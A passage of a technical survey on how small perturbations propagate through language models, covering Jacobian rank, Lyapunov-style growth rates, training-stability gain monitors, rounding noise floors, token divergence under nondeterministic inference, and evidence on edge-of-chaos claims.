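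| Model | Effective rank as trained (c = 1) | Non-normal part removed (c = 0) | Non-normal part doubled (c = 2) | Non-normal part replaced by random numbers of equal total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 45.4 | 2.5 | 216 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 55.5 | 314 | 12.4 | 349 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.9 | 39.3 | 1.6 | – |

Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank about sixfold in each trained model, but hardly changed it in untrained OLMo. Replacing it with random numbers of the same total size widened the response instead of narrowing it, so the learned arrangement of the non-normal part matters more than its amount. In Llama, expressing the same arrangement in a random basis gave an effective rank of 16.5, fairly close to the trained value. In OLMo the same change gave 305, so the trained basis is also essential in that model.

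The trained values for Llama and OLMo differ slightly from the earlier 6.7 and 42, although both sets of values are for the same matrix products. Both calculations discarded small singular values after each multiplication, but they worked through the layers in opposite orders. A difference of a few directions between two such measurements may therefore be due to numerical error.

### Probes for a response with few directions

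As the second section showed, random probes understate the worst case. If Llama responded equally to seven of 4,096 directions and not at all to the rest, a random disturbance would typically have √(7/4,096), or about 4%, of the worst-case effect. If the seven singular values were unequal, the percentage would be smaller.

Random measurements also vary more when fewer directions respond. The squared response to one random probe has a typical error of about 53% when seven directions respond equally, compared with 7% when 436 do.

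Power iteration through the whole stack finds the direction in which a perturbation grows most. To find several such directions, the tester can run it on ten vectors at once and use QR decompositions to keep them at right angles. Five rounds take roughly 200 forward passes. The result applies to one text, so the tester should repeat the search on other texts before reusing the directions.

The tester can then check whether a realistic input change moves the residual stream along these directions. For example, replacing a word with a synonym shifts the stream after the first layer by a known vector. If almost none of that vector lies in the responsive directions, the output should change little even when the spectral norm is large, provided the shift is small enough for the Jacobian to approximate its effect.

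Fernando and Guitchounts also looked for single coordinates that respond unusually strongly. They sorted coordinates into groups with correlated activity and identified those linked to several groups. Disturbances to these linking coordinates grew more than disturbances to other coordinates in 24 of 32 layers in trained OLMo, and in none before training. But the typical difference was only a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect was reversed in 13 of Gemma's 42 layers. A coordinate's position among the groups is therefore a poor basis for choosing probes.

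### Limits of the averaged Jacobians

Fernando and Guitchounts computed these Jacobians by passing each token's state through an isolated copy of each layer, without the rest of the text. With only one token to attend to, the attention weight is always 1 and the softmax Jacobian is zero. The Jacobians therefore omit how attention weights respond to a perturbation and how a perturbation spreads from one token to another. The value of 6.7 describes how a token's own stream responds, and the effective rank could be higher or lower for a model reading a long prompt.

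The eigenvalues and the Schur test also rely on an average Jacobian for each layer. Suppose each of two layers multiplies a direction by 1.8 on one text and by 0.2 on another. The average Jacobians leave the direction unchanged, but the two layers together multiply it by 3.24 on the first text and by 0.04 on the second. To measure growth for a particular prompt, an operator has to multiply the Jacobians for that prompt.

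Non-normality was removed from this linear approximation, not from the running model. Removing it shows where the narrow response comes from mathematically, but not how the generated text would change.

### Growth rates per layer

Farid measured smaller models with the attention between tokens included, treating the residual streams of a 16-token text as one state. To separate the growth of a disturbance from the growth of the state itself, Farid subtracts one from the other:

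relative exponent = ln σ_ℓ − ln(‖x(ℓ+1)‖/‖x(ℓ)‖),

where σ_ℓ is the layer's spectral norm. In the model Pythia-160M, the average over the layers rose from 0.59 before training to 2.17 at the end. The exponent of the whole stack, which does not subtract the growth of the state, rose only from 0.45 to 0.58.

These rates differ so much because consecutive layers stretch different directions. Over twelve layers, an exponent of 0.58 corresponds to a worst-case stretch of about 1,000, whereas multiplying the layers' spectral norms would give tens of trillions. Fernando and Guitchounts found a similar mismatch in Llama, where one layer's strongest output directions overlapped with the next layer's most sensitive directions no more than by chance. A monitor that adds up the worst rates of single layers would therefore greatly overestimate how much any disturbance grows across the network.

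A different layerwise measure goes by the name "quasi-Lyapunov exponent". Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, define it for a tiny disturbance that has size |δₘ| at layer m and |δₙ| at layer n:

λ(m, n) = (1/(n − m)) ln(|δₙ|/|δₘ|).

They acknowledge that the layers differ from one another and are finite in number. Both facts matter because a true Lyapunov exponent does not depend on the units or, for nearly all disturbances, on the starting direction. Over a long run, the effect of a single change of scale on the exponent shrinks toward zero. Over 40 layers, a tenfold increase in the scale of the last state adds 0.06 to the exponent, and over a single layer it adds 2.3. The result also depends on the starting direction when only a few of thousands of directions respond.

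Another problem is that the state itself grows. In the 40-layer Qwen model that Li and colleagues examined, the logarithm of the state's length rose by 0.27 per layer up to layer 9 and by 0.075 per layer after that. A disturbance that grew at the same rate as the state would have a positive exponent throughout, even though its size relative to the state stayed constant.

Li and colleagues propose making the disturbance proportional to the state, δ = kx, to allow for these differences in size. But this disturbance changes only the length of x, so the normalization before the attention block removes it. The attention block's output therefore doesn't change, and only the skip connection passes the disturbance on.

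In the experiment they illustrate, they instead changed one coordinate of one token in the sentence "Cats are animals" and compared the coordinates of the next layer's output with and without the change. They labelled a coordinate divergent if it changed by more than the original disturbance. Coordinates were mostly convergent in early layers, and more were divergent in later ones. This labelling can miss growth spread across many coordinates. If a disturbance of 1 changed each of the model's 5,120 coordinates by 0.1, every coordinate would count as convergent, although the disturbance's Euclidean length had grown to 7.2.

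They also set the 5% of activations nearest zero to exactly zero at every layer, and accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. This shows that the model is sensitive to the intervention, but because the intervention disturbs every layer, the result doesn't measure how fast a single small perturbation grows.

The quasi-Lyapunov exponent is a finite-time growth rate for one chosen disturbance, and a positive value is not evidence of chaos. The term "Lyapunov exponent" fits better when the same map acts repeatedly. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) fed a small language model's output back into its input for 2,000 steps and measured a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 per step.

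### Monitoring gain in large models

Developers of large models have used simpler measures of gain, mainly to understand failures during training. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the AI company DeepSeek studied hyper-connections, which widen the residual stream into several parallel streams (four in their experiments), each as wide as the original. A learned matrix H replaces the identity in the skip connection and mixes the streams. Over many layers, the direct path multiplies the widened stream by the product of these matrices.

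They tracked the largest sum of absolute values in any row of this product, which bounds how much the forward signal can grow, and the largest such sum in any column, which does the same for the backward signal. This takes very little computation because the matrices are only four by four. Gains multiply, so sixty matrices with a gain of 1.14 each can have a combined gain of about 2,600.

The gain peaked at nearly 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. This model's training loss had risen unexpectedly around step 12,000, and its gradients had become unstable. Xie and colleagues used the gain to explain the problem afterwards, which is weaker evidence than a warning beforehand. Despite the high gain, the final model beat an ordinary model of the same size on all eight benchmarks they report.

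The remedy is to make each H doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to one. Such matrices and their products have a spectral norm of at most one. The program approximates the constraint with 20 rounds of rescaling, and the gain over the whole depth stayed below about 1.6. The constrained model trained without the surge and scored higher than the unconstrained one on seven of the eight benchmarks. DeepSeek adopted the constraint in the model series that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

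The constraint also weakens differences between streams. If there are two streams and H has rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), a disturbance common to both passes through unchanged, but a difference between them shrinks to 40% of its size at each layer. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) criticises the constraint for limiting what the model can express and warns that approximation errors can build up over many layers. The gain also measures only the direct path, so a gain of one does not limit what the attention and MLP blocks add.

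Looped transformers reuse one group of layers many times, which makes depth much more like time. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write the loop as

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e),

where h is the state, e is the encoded input, A and B are matrices, and R contains the nonlinear part. During training they tracked the length of the state and the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Runs that diverged had learned a radius of one or more, while runs that converged kept it below one.

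Prairie and colleagues then designed a version in which A is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while the ordinary version succeeded only at the lowest. They also had to normalize the input e to prevent sudden rises in the loss late in training, so a spectral radius below one does not rule out every instability. Normalization inside the layers does not rule out every instability either. The models in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) use RMSNorm in each layer, and their residual states still exploded. Normalization limits the size of each block's input, but block outputs can keep accumulating in the residual stream.

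A loop can also be too stable. According to *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), if the spectral radius of the full loop's Jacobian at a fixed point is below one, the influence of the starting state fades exponentially. A model that receives its input only as the starting state then gradually loses that input. Prairie and colleagues' loop avoids this by adding the input e again at each pass.

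Buehlmaier used small models with random weights to test how well the radius of A indicates the stability of the whole loop. With A = 0.3·I, the radius suggests a stability margin of 0.7, but the full Jacobian, which includes the nonlinear part, had an average margin of 0.16 at the fixed points. One of ten models had not settled after 20,000 iterations, although its state remained bounded. With A = 0.95·I, the full Jacobian's average margin was 0.012, and two of ten models did not settle.

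An average over channels can hide a single channel that brings the system close to instability. When Buehlmaier raised one of 32 diagonal entries from 0.5 to 0.99, their mean rose only to 0.515, but the margin of the full loop shrank from 0.099 to 0.009. The state then took 1,535 iterations to settle instead of 168. Buehlmaier recommends monitoring the largest entry, the change in the state from one iteration to the next, and the spectral radius of the full Jacobian once the state has settled.

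A large stability margin does not guarantee a useful answer. Buehlmaier trained a looped model with eight iterations to copy a symbol across several positions. Training lowered the spectral radius at the fixed point from 0.84 to about 0.72, which made the loop more stable. But the model answered correctly only when it stopped within a few iterations of the eighth, and it no longer gave the correct answer by the time its state had settled.

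## Measuring how generated text diverges after a tiny change

A language model's layers can amplify a disturbance without changing the text it writes, because the model turns its final state into a choice between separate tokens. To measure the effect on the text, a tester runs the model with and without a tiny change and compares the two outputs. The change must be large enough to stand out from rounding errors in the model's arithmetic.

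### How small a test disturbance can be

Suppose a program computes y = 2x and rounds the result to three decimals. If a tester raises x by 0.0001, the result stays the same at four out of five starting points and rises by 0.001 at the rest. The estimated slope is then 0 or 10, although the true slope is 2. If the tester raises x by 0.1 instead, every estimate lies between 1.99 and 2.01.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues showed in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) that language models behave similarly. They disturbed the embeddings, the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens, and measured the finite-difference slope from the second section, calling it the "directional condition number". The output here is the model's last hidden state, which the model uses to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

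They found three regimes. In the constant regime, rounding removes the disturbance and the output stays bit-for-bit identical. In the chaotic regime, the disturbance survives but mainly changes how later calculations round. In the signal-dominated regime, the output changes as the Jacobian predicts.

In Llama-3.1-8B, with 32-bit arithmetic, a disturbance of 0.1 grew most along the directions with the largest singular values. A disturbance of 10⁻¹⁰ grew similarly along those directions, single coordinates and a random direction. The output began to change at a disturbance of about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. This threshold varied only about threefold across directions whose singular values ranged from 615 to almost zero.

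Islam and colleagues also moved the input along a line in tiny steps and computed the slope between neighbouring points. They used 100 prompts per dataset for Llama and 10 for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Model | Prompts | Median slope | Mean slope | Largest change in the last hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.0146 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.0001 |
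| GPT-OSS-20B | General knowledge | 0 | 263,000 | 0.0003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harmful requests | 0 | 676,000 | 0.0003 |

The median is 0 because most steps are too small to affect the output. The mean is huge because a few steps make the output jump, and the calculation divides each jump by the tiny step. For example, suppose 100 out of 1,000 steps of 10⁻¹¹ each cause a jump of 0.00001. Each jump counts as a slope of one million, so the mean is 100,000 and the median is 0. Even if all the jumps pointed the same way, the output would move by only 0.001 in total.

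A mean slope in the millions therefore does not show that a realistic change would grow a millionfold. In three of the four rows, the gap between the two highest logits stayed the same to four decimals. In the row with the largest change, the gap averaged 0.535 and its minimum was 0.504.

Such jumps matter when two tokens are nearly tied. The researchers adjusted the embedding of "The capital of France is" until the two highest logits were almost equal, then tested a grid of disturbances no larger than 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions. Neighbouring grid points produced different top tokens roughly 16% of the time. This result shows what can happen near a tie, but because the researchers constructed the tie, it doesn't show how often a model comes that close to one.

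### Staying above the noise floor

The noise floor is the size of disturbance below which rounding error hides the true response. Let ε be the size of the disturbance, S the true slope in the tested direction and η the change in the output that rounding alone can cause. The measured change is then Sε with an error of up to about η, so the slope is off by up to η/ε. To keep the relative error below a, the tester needs

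ε ≥ η / (a S).

With η = 0.0001, a true slope of 600 and an acceptable error of 10%, the disturbance must be at least 0.0000017. With a disturbance of 10⁻¹⁰, rounding alone could produce an apparent slope of one million. A direction with a slope of 1 needs a disturbance of at least 0.001, so weak responses are harder to measure.

The tester can find the usable range by increasing the disturbance tenfold at a time. If the output change stays about the same, it comes mostly from rounding. The slope is reliable in the range where the output change also grows tenfold. At still larger disturbances, the output change stops growing in proportion because the network is no longer close to linear.

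Averaging can lower the noise floor. Islam and colleagues measured the slope once along the strongest direction and got a value above 900, although the largest singular value was 615. They then added tiny random shifts of about 10⁻⁹ to both inputs and averaged the outputs before taking the difference. With 100 shifts, which take 200 forward passes, the estimate settled near 600. Averaging the slopes would not work as well, because lengths are never negative and their errors cannot cancel.

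The number format affects the floor most. Float32 stores 23 binary digits after the leading one, float16 stores 10 and bfloat16 stores 7. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that processing prompts in groups of different sizes caused a rounding disturbance 8,192 times as large in float16 as in float32, and 8 times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, as expected from the digit counts. If η scales the same way, the minimum disturbance of 0.0000017 becomes 0.014 in float16 and 0.11 in bfloat16.

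### A disturbance that stays hidden until a token flips

Jaca and colleagues followed disturbances through the layers and into the generated text. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They ran it in float16 with greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit.

The MLP stretched disturbances more towards the last layers, and it enlarged even random ones on average, except in the first few layers. Attention's maximum stretch grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Layer measurements on a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, gave similar results.

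A disturbance that passed through all parts together grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to the initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the initial disturbance almost exactly doubled the response, as the Jacobian predicts. For very small disturbances, the response stayed at a constant minimum.

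Jaca and colleagues put this floor at about 0.0005, the spacing of float16 numbers between 0.5 and 1, where most of the activations lie. Their main disturbances, 0.00035 and 0.0004, are smaller, and they used 0.0001 in one experiment. This comparison is inconclusive because the floor is a step in one coordinate, while 0.00035 is the length of a whole vector.

A disturbance of length 0.00035 spread over the 1,536 coordinates of a single token changes each by about 0.000009, and spreading it over a whole prompt makes the changes smaller still. Float16 numbers near 0.02 are 0.000015 apart. If the embedding coordinates are about that size, rounding removes many of the changes and enlarges others to 0.000015, so the model receives a different disturbance from the intended one. The text experiments are therefore best read as tests of disturbances close to rounding error. Repeating them in float32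 would show how much the rounding matters.

About 90% of the pairs of runs followed the same pattern. At first, the disturbance had no visible effect. Both runs chose the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed. Every later prediction depends on that token, so the distance jumped, and it soon stopped growing.

The researchers also limited attention to the last w tokens, using the disturbance of 0.0001. With w = 1, no token could pass a disturbance on to the next, so the texts never diverged. The texts diverged almost at once with very small windows, stayed identical with medium windows, and diverged after a delay with large windows.

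The stable middle range follows from the design of the model. Each layer can carry a disturbance forward by at most w − 1 tokens, so in this 28-layer model the disturbance disappears after 28(w − 1) identical tokens, or 252 tokens for w = 10. The experiment confirms that attention carries the disturbance from token to token. The only other route in a transformer is through the chosen tokens themselves.

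### Whether "chaos" is the right word

Estimating a Lyapunov exponent requires a stretch of steady growth, which these runs hardly have. Before the first different token, the texts are identical and the distance between their hidden states may be falling. Afterwards, the distance rises close to its maximum within a few tokens. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that exponential curves generally fit their data poorly.

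When they compared whole sentences, using a separate model to turn each one into a vector, the distance grew more smoothly. But a sentence vector averages over many tokens, so it would smooth out even a sudden jump.

They offer two further signs of chaos. Plots that mark when a text returns to an earlier region of the state space show many short diagonal lines, as they do for known chaotic systems. Last-layer states also seem to occupy far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available, although the estimate depends on the distance measure. Text that stays on one topic for a while and then moves to another might produce both patterns without chaos.

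Texts that diverge do not always keep moving apart. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) compared 100-token outputs from two mathematically equivalent ways of running a model in float16. Two thirds of the outputs that diverged went on to share a run of eight tokens with the original. The evidence supports extreme sensitivity at certain tokens, but it does not establish a positive Lyapunov exponent. The "chaotic regime" of Islam and colleagues refers to rounding noise within a single pass through the layers, not to divergence between generated texts.

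### First-divergence time

First-divergence time is the number of tokens generated before two nearly identical runs choose different tokens. It requires no distance measure and no fitted curve, and Jaca and colleagues recommend it as the more robust quantity. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the prompts, hardware, number format and maximum length, and use greedy decoding.
2. Run every prompt twice without any change. If the outputs differ, the system has variation of its own that the test must account for.
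3. Make the change, run the prompts again and count the identical tokens before the first difference.
4. If two outputs never differ, record the time as "at least" the length of the text.
5. Report the share of prompts that have diverged by several fixed lengths.

Suppose ten prompts each produce a pair of 128-token outputs, one with the tiny change and one without. Five pairs first differ at tokens 12, 30, 41, 62 and 90, and the other five never differ. So 40% of pairs have diverged by token 64 and 50% by token 128. Averaging only the five positions gives 47, which is misleading as a typical point of divergence because it leaves out the pairs that never differ.

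A rate per token uses all ten pairs. There were five divergences in 12 + 30 + 41 + 62 + 90 + 5 · 128 = 875 compared tokens, or 0.0057 per token. If the rate stays constant, 94% of the pairs will have diverged by token 500 (1 − (1 − 0.0057)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94). A first-divergence result is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the text.

*Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) applied such a test to Qwen3-0.6B in bfloat16. Two identical runs agreed on all 60 prompts. Khan and R then switched to speculative decoding, which saves time by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one pass. It would yield the same text in exact arithmetic, but 32% of 150 outputs had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. Padding the prompts with filler tokens changed 68% of outputs.

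According to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the chosen token flips exactly when another token's logit rises, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. If the two highest logits are 5.00 and 4.95, raising both by 1 doesn't change the choice, but lowering the first by 0.03 and raising the second by 0.03 does. In the tests by Khan and R, all 296 first divergences occurred at gaps of 0.375 or less, while only 10.9% of all positions had gaps that small.

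This condition also makes the rate predictable. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gaps at 2.6 million positions. For small x, the share of positions with a gap below x was about ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. If rounding shifts the gap by Δ, and half of all shifts favour the runner-up, the chance of a flip per token is about

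p = ½ ρ |Δ|.

In bfloat16, running the model on a different type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, this gives p = 0.0032, so 27% of texts diverge within 100 tokens and 79% within 500. Calculating in float32 reduced the median shift to as little as 0.000018, which lowers the 500-token figure to 0.05%. Making the calculation ten times more precise makes flips ten times rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

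A fuller version of this estimate was typically about 1.5 times the measured share of diverging problems. It includes no growth rate from token to token and treats every token as a new chance for a near-tie to flip. This level of agreement suggests that exponential growth is not needed to explain when texts first diverge.

### Different answers from an unchanged prompt

Users of commercial models often get different text from the same prompt, even with greedy decoding, ultimately because the order of addition affects rounding. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

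*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) explains why the order changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU programs, called kernels, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The same batch always gives the same result, but a user can't control how many other people are sending requests.

Horace He asked Qwen3-235B a thousand times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but they led to different continuations.

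The effect on scores can be large. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model ran in bfloat16, over 90% of its answers to one set of mathematics problems diverged, compared with 2.2% in float32. On a 30-problem competition test, the standard deviation of its bfloat16 accuracy across the 12 settings was 9 percentage points, or about three answers.

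Several groups have developed remedies, with different costs.

| Remedy | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels that add in the same order for every batch size (Thinking Machines) | 1,000 identical answers instead of 80 versions | 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test |
| Store weights in bfloat16 but calculate in float32 (Yuan and colleagues) | Under 3.4% of problems diverge | Slower than bfloat16, but 34% less memory than full float32 |
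| Float32 calculation with the same order of addition on every GPU (Cooper and colleagues) | At most 0.08% of problems diverge across three GPU types, instead of 31–100% | 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as the previous method |
| Recalculate the logits in float32 at near-ties (Du and colleagues) | Bfloat16 and float16 agree on 63% of prompts instead of 41% | Under 4% more time, but no benefit in batches of eight or more |
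| Train the model to widen the gap between its top two tokens (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*) | 38.1% of outputs diverge instead of 53.8% | 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy |

Some serving software now offers an optional deterministic mode. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials, while its deterministic mode always produced only one.

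A small gap between the top two logits can serve as a warning while the model runs, as *MarginGate* (2026) proposes. Khan and R had the model return to one token per pass whenever the gap was small, but this only reduced the number of outputs that differed from the reference from 61 to 58 out of 100, because the stored results of earlier passes already contained rounding differences. Recomputing those results as well removed every difference but took 7.2 passes per token instead of 1.

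A repeatable output may not be the most accurate one. When Khan and R gave every pass the same width, decoding with and without guessed tokens agreed on all 100 prompts, but 66 of the outputs differed from the one-token reference. Determinism also doesn't make the model less sensitive, because a change to the prompt can still flip a near-tie. A tester can turn deterministic mode on to isolate the effect of a chosen disturbance, and off to measure the variation users experience.

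### Tests that need only the output

Someone who can only send prompts and read answers can't add a small vector to the embeddings, but they can repeat prompts and reword them. Some services also report the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The difference between two of these equals the difference between the logits, so the user can still see when two tokens are nearly tied.

Rewording changes more than rounding does, and a wide gap protects less against it. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) reports a similar contrast in text classifiers. Changes in the arithmetic alone flipped labels only when two classes were nearly tied. Adding filler tokens, which changed the input by shifting the positions of the real tokens, flipped labels across a wide range of confidence.

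Even an unnoticed change in the prompt's wording can affect a test. The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date. When a test by Cooper and colleagues ran past midnight, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6% of the prompts to produce different text on different GPUs. Any comparison has to keep the date and every other hidden part of the prompt fixed.

Most differences in wording are harmless, so the tester should score the text and the answer separately. Du and colleagues did this for models they ran in both bfloat16 and float16. A small model produced identical text for 41% of mathematics problems but the same final number for 58%. On programming tasks, another model wrote identical code only 26.2% of the time, but the two versions passed or failed the same tests in 97.6% of cases.

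Average accuracy can hide changed answers. In the same experiments, one model solved 27% of 100 mathematics problems in one format and 28% in the other. But 9 problems were correct only in the first format and 10 only in the second, so 19% of the results had changed. With a more accurate model, 2% changed. Rounding caused these changes, so they are a baseline for a rewording test, not an estimate of its result. Islam and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which giving the model a persona in the prompt turned 13.78% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

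A rewording test therefore needs the unchanged prompt as a control. The tester sends each question twice in its original form and once in a new form that a person has checked for equal meaning. The tester compares the final numbers for arithmetic questions and the results of running the code for programming questions. For open-ended questions, a reader needs to judge whether the answers make the same claims. If the service picks tokens at random, the tester runs each form many times and compares how often each answer appears.

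Suppose that in a test of 200 questions, repeating the prompt changes the text in 70% of cases and the answer in 4%. Rewording the prompt changes the text in every case and the answer in 11%. The 7-point difference in answer changes is the effect of the rewording, with a standard error of about 2.6 points. First-divergence time would be useless here because most reworded prompts lead to different text within a few words.

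The test should also include changes that ought to alter the answer, such as a different number in an arithmetic problem. If it used only harmless rewordings, a model that gave the same reply to every prompt would pass.

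## Deciding which readings are healthy

Operators need to know which values to expect before they can use a Lyapunov exponent or a gradient norm as a check. The evidence doesn't justify using a largest Lyapunov exponent near zero, known as the edge of chaos, as a standard for trained networks in general. This is the most popular candidate for a single target for every network, but the best evidence for it comes from random networks on tasks that need memory.

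### From random networks to computation

The phrase *computation at the edge of chaos* comes from Christopher Langton's work on cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple local rules. In *Chaos in random neural networks* (1988), Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers derived the transition to chaos for neural networks. In their theory, which is exact for infinitely many randomly connected units, activity is stationary below a critical gain and chaotic above it. They did not test whether the networks could compute anything.

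The exponent can jump past zero at the transition to chaos. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, replaced the usual tanh curve in this model with other curves. If the slope of the curve at zero is a local minimum, chaos starts abruptly, with an exponent already well above zero. An operator who waited for the exponent to gradually reach zero might get no warning.

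*Real-time computation at the edge of chaos in recurrent neural networks*, a 2004 paper on random networks of threshold units, linked the edge of chaos to computation in networks with changing input. A companion paper by Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein, *At the Edge of Chaos*, uses a similar but more general model, in which each unit's state is either 0 or 1 and each unit receives signals from K others. The network is at the edge when flipping one of these signals changes the unit's state with probability 1/K, so that one wrong bit causes, on average, one wrong bit at the next step.

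The researchers left the random connections unchanged and trained only a linear readout. In one task, the readout had to report the parity of three successive input bits (whether the number of ones was odd) after longer and longer delays. Other tests used random yes-or-no functions of the last five bits. The networks performed best close to the edge.

To explain this, Natschläger and colleagues measured how far apart two different inputs drive the network's state. They then subtracted the distance that remains when only the starting states differ, which is much of the total in a chaotic network, and the distance that the newest input causes by itself, which is nearly all of the total in a strongly ordered one. The remainder, which reflects differences between earlier inputs, was largest near the boundary between order and chaos.

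The researchers also let each unit scale its own weights until it met the 1/K condition. After this scaling, networks that had started out chaotic or ordered did as well on the parity task as networks the researchers had tuned to the edge. This is fairly good causal evidence, because nobody trained the recurrent weights on the task. But the tasks require both memory and a nonlinear combination of bits, and a network near the edge is well suited to both.

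### What the studies of trained image networks measured

Feng, Zhang and Lai (2020), in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, extended the claim to trained networks that classify images. Such a network normally processes each image once, so it has no dynamics over time. They created some by giving a late hidden layer as many units as the image has pixel values, and feeding that layer's output back in as a new image, over and over. They then computed the Jacobian J* at the average state that the repetition led to. Their theory puts the edge of chaos at

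‖J*‖_F / √N = 1,

where N is the number of pixel values.

In a network with two hidden layers, trained on small images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), this number was around 1 at epoch 7 of 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when test loss was lowest. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 also had its lowest test loss near the edge, at epoch 5. The Jacobian took too much computation for two much deeper designs, ResNet and DenseNet, so Feng and colleagues instead followed two nearly identical images through the repetition and measured how far apart they ended up. Training moved both designs from chaos towards the edge as accuracy improved, although some very deep DenseNets stayed chaotic unless the training included measures against overfitting.

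The formula assumes that the Jacobian resembles a large matrix of independent random numbers. But for 784 pixels, a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 28 also gives exactly 1. With such a matrix, a disturbance grows 28-fold per repetition if the matrix maps the direction it amplifies onto itself, but disappears after two repetitions if it maps that direction to one it sends to zero. The state reached by repetition may also look nothing like a real image, so the result is weak evidence of how the network responds to the images it classifies.

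Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, used a network with one hidden layer of 784 tanh units, simple enough that its position relative to the edge of chaos can be calculated from its weights. If the weights have a mean near zero and variance J²/784 for a scalar J, the edge lies at J = 1. Training began at J = 0.5, and J² grew linearly with the number of epochs until the network reached the edge. The test loss was lowest near the edge.

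That coincidence is hard to interpret. The weights grow throughout training, while test loss commonly falls and then rises as the network overfits, so the two events could occur together for unrelated reasons. An untrained network whose random weights have variance 1/784 is also exactly at the edge, yet it classifies clothing no better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues also intervened by adding weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each update. A strength of 0.00009 held the network at the edge and gave the highest test accuracy of the strengths they tried. But weight decay is also a standard remedy for overfitting, and could have raised accuracy for that reason alone.

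### Repeated self-attention

The most direct evidence for transformers comes from Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*. Their model applies the same attention block again and again:

X(t+1) = RMSNorm(X(t) + η(C + MSA(X(t)))).

X holds the token states, C is the encoded input, MSA is attention with several heads, and η is the step size. RMSNorm here scales each token's vector to length one and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor γ. In the transformer layers described earlier, the skip connection bypasses normalization. Here the whole state passes through it, so normalization limits the full Jacobian:

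‖J‖ ≤ (max|γ| / R) · (1 + η‖J_MSA‖),

where R is the shortest length of any token's vector just before normalization. With a largest γ of 0.8, η = 1 and an attention Jacobian of norm 5, the bound is 1.2 for R = 4 and 0.6 for R = 8. In the second case every small disturbance must shrink. The paper describes the bound as looser than what the experiments show.

The main task was Sudoku. The models trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, using 16 passes through the block, and were also tested on harder puzzles with 17 to 34. Only models with normalization reached high accuracy, and their exponents clustered around zero. The largest exponent of successful models was about 0.1. Models whose symmetric weights force them to settle had negative exponents and lower accuracy. Exponents were similar on CIFAR-10, and a language model with 96 million parameters had a largest exponent of 0.196.

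Calling these values "near zero" understates their effect. Over 16 passes, an exponent of 0.1 multiplies a disturbance by 5, and one of 0.196 multiplies it by 23. Tomihari and Karakida computed the exponents over only 16 steps on one randomly chosen sample, so the exponents could include temporary growth. In a separate test, they added a tiny disturbance after 128 passes, and the distance between the runs with and without it grew exponentially, which supports a positive long-run exponent in at least one model.

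The comparison with unnormalized models is weaker. The normalized Sudoku models were trained for 100 epochs, while the unnormalized and symmetric models were trained for only one because longer training was unstable. Their low accuracy may reflect the short training as much as their exponents. The models also lack the positional encoding, masking and MLP blocks that ordinary language models have. The MLP can stretch disturbances considerably, as shown in the section on layers.

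Tomihari and Karakida also tested a regularizer, a penalty added to the training loss:

R_spec = Σ (σ(W)² − 1)² + Σ ‖b‖⁴.

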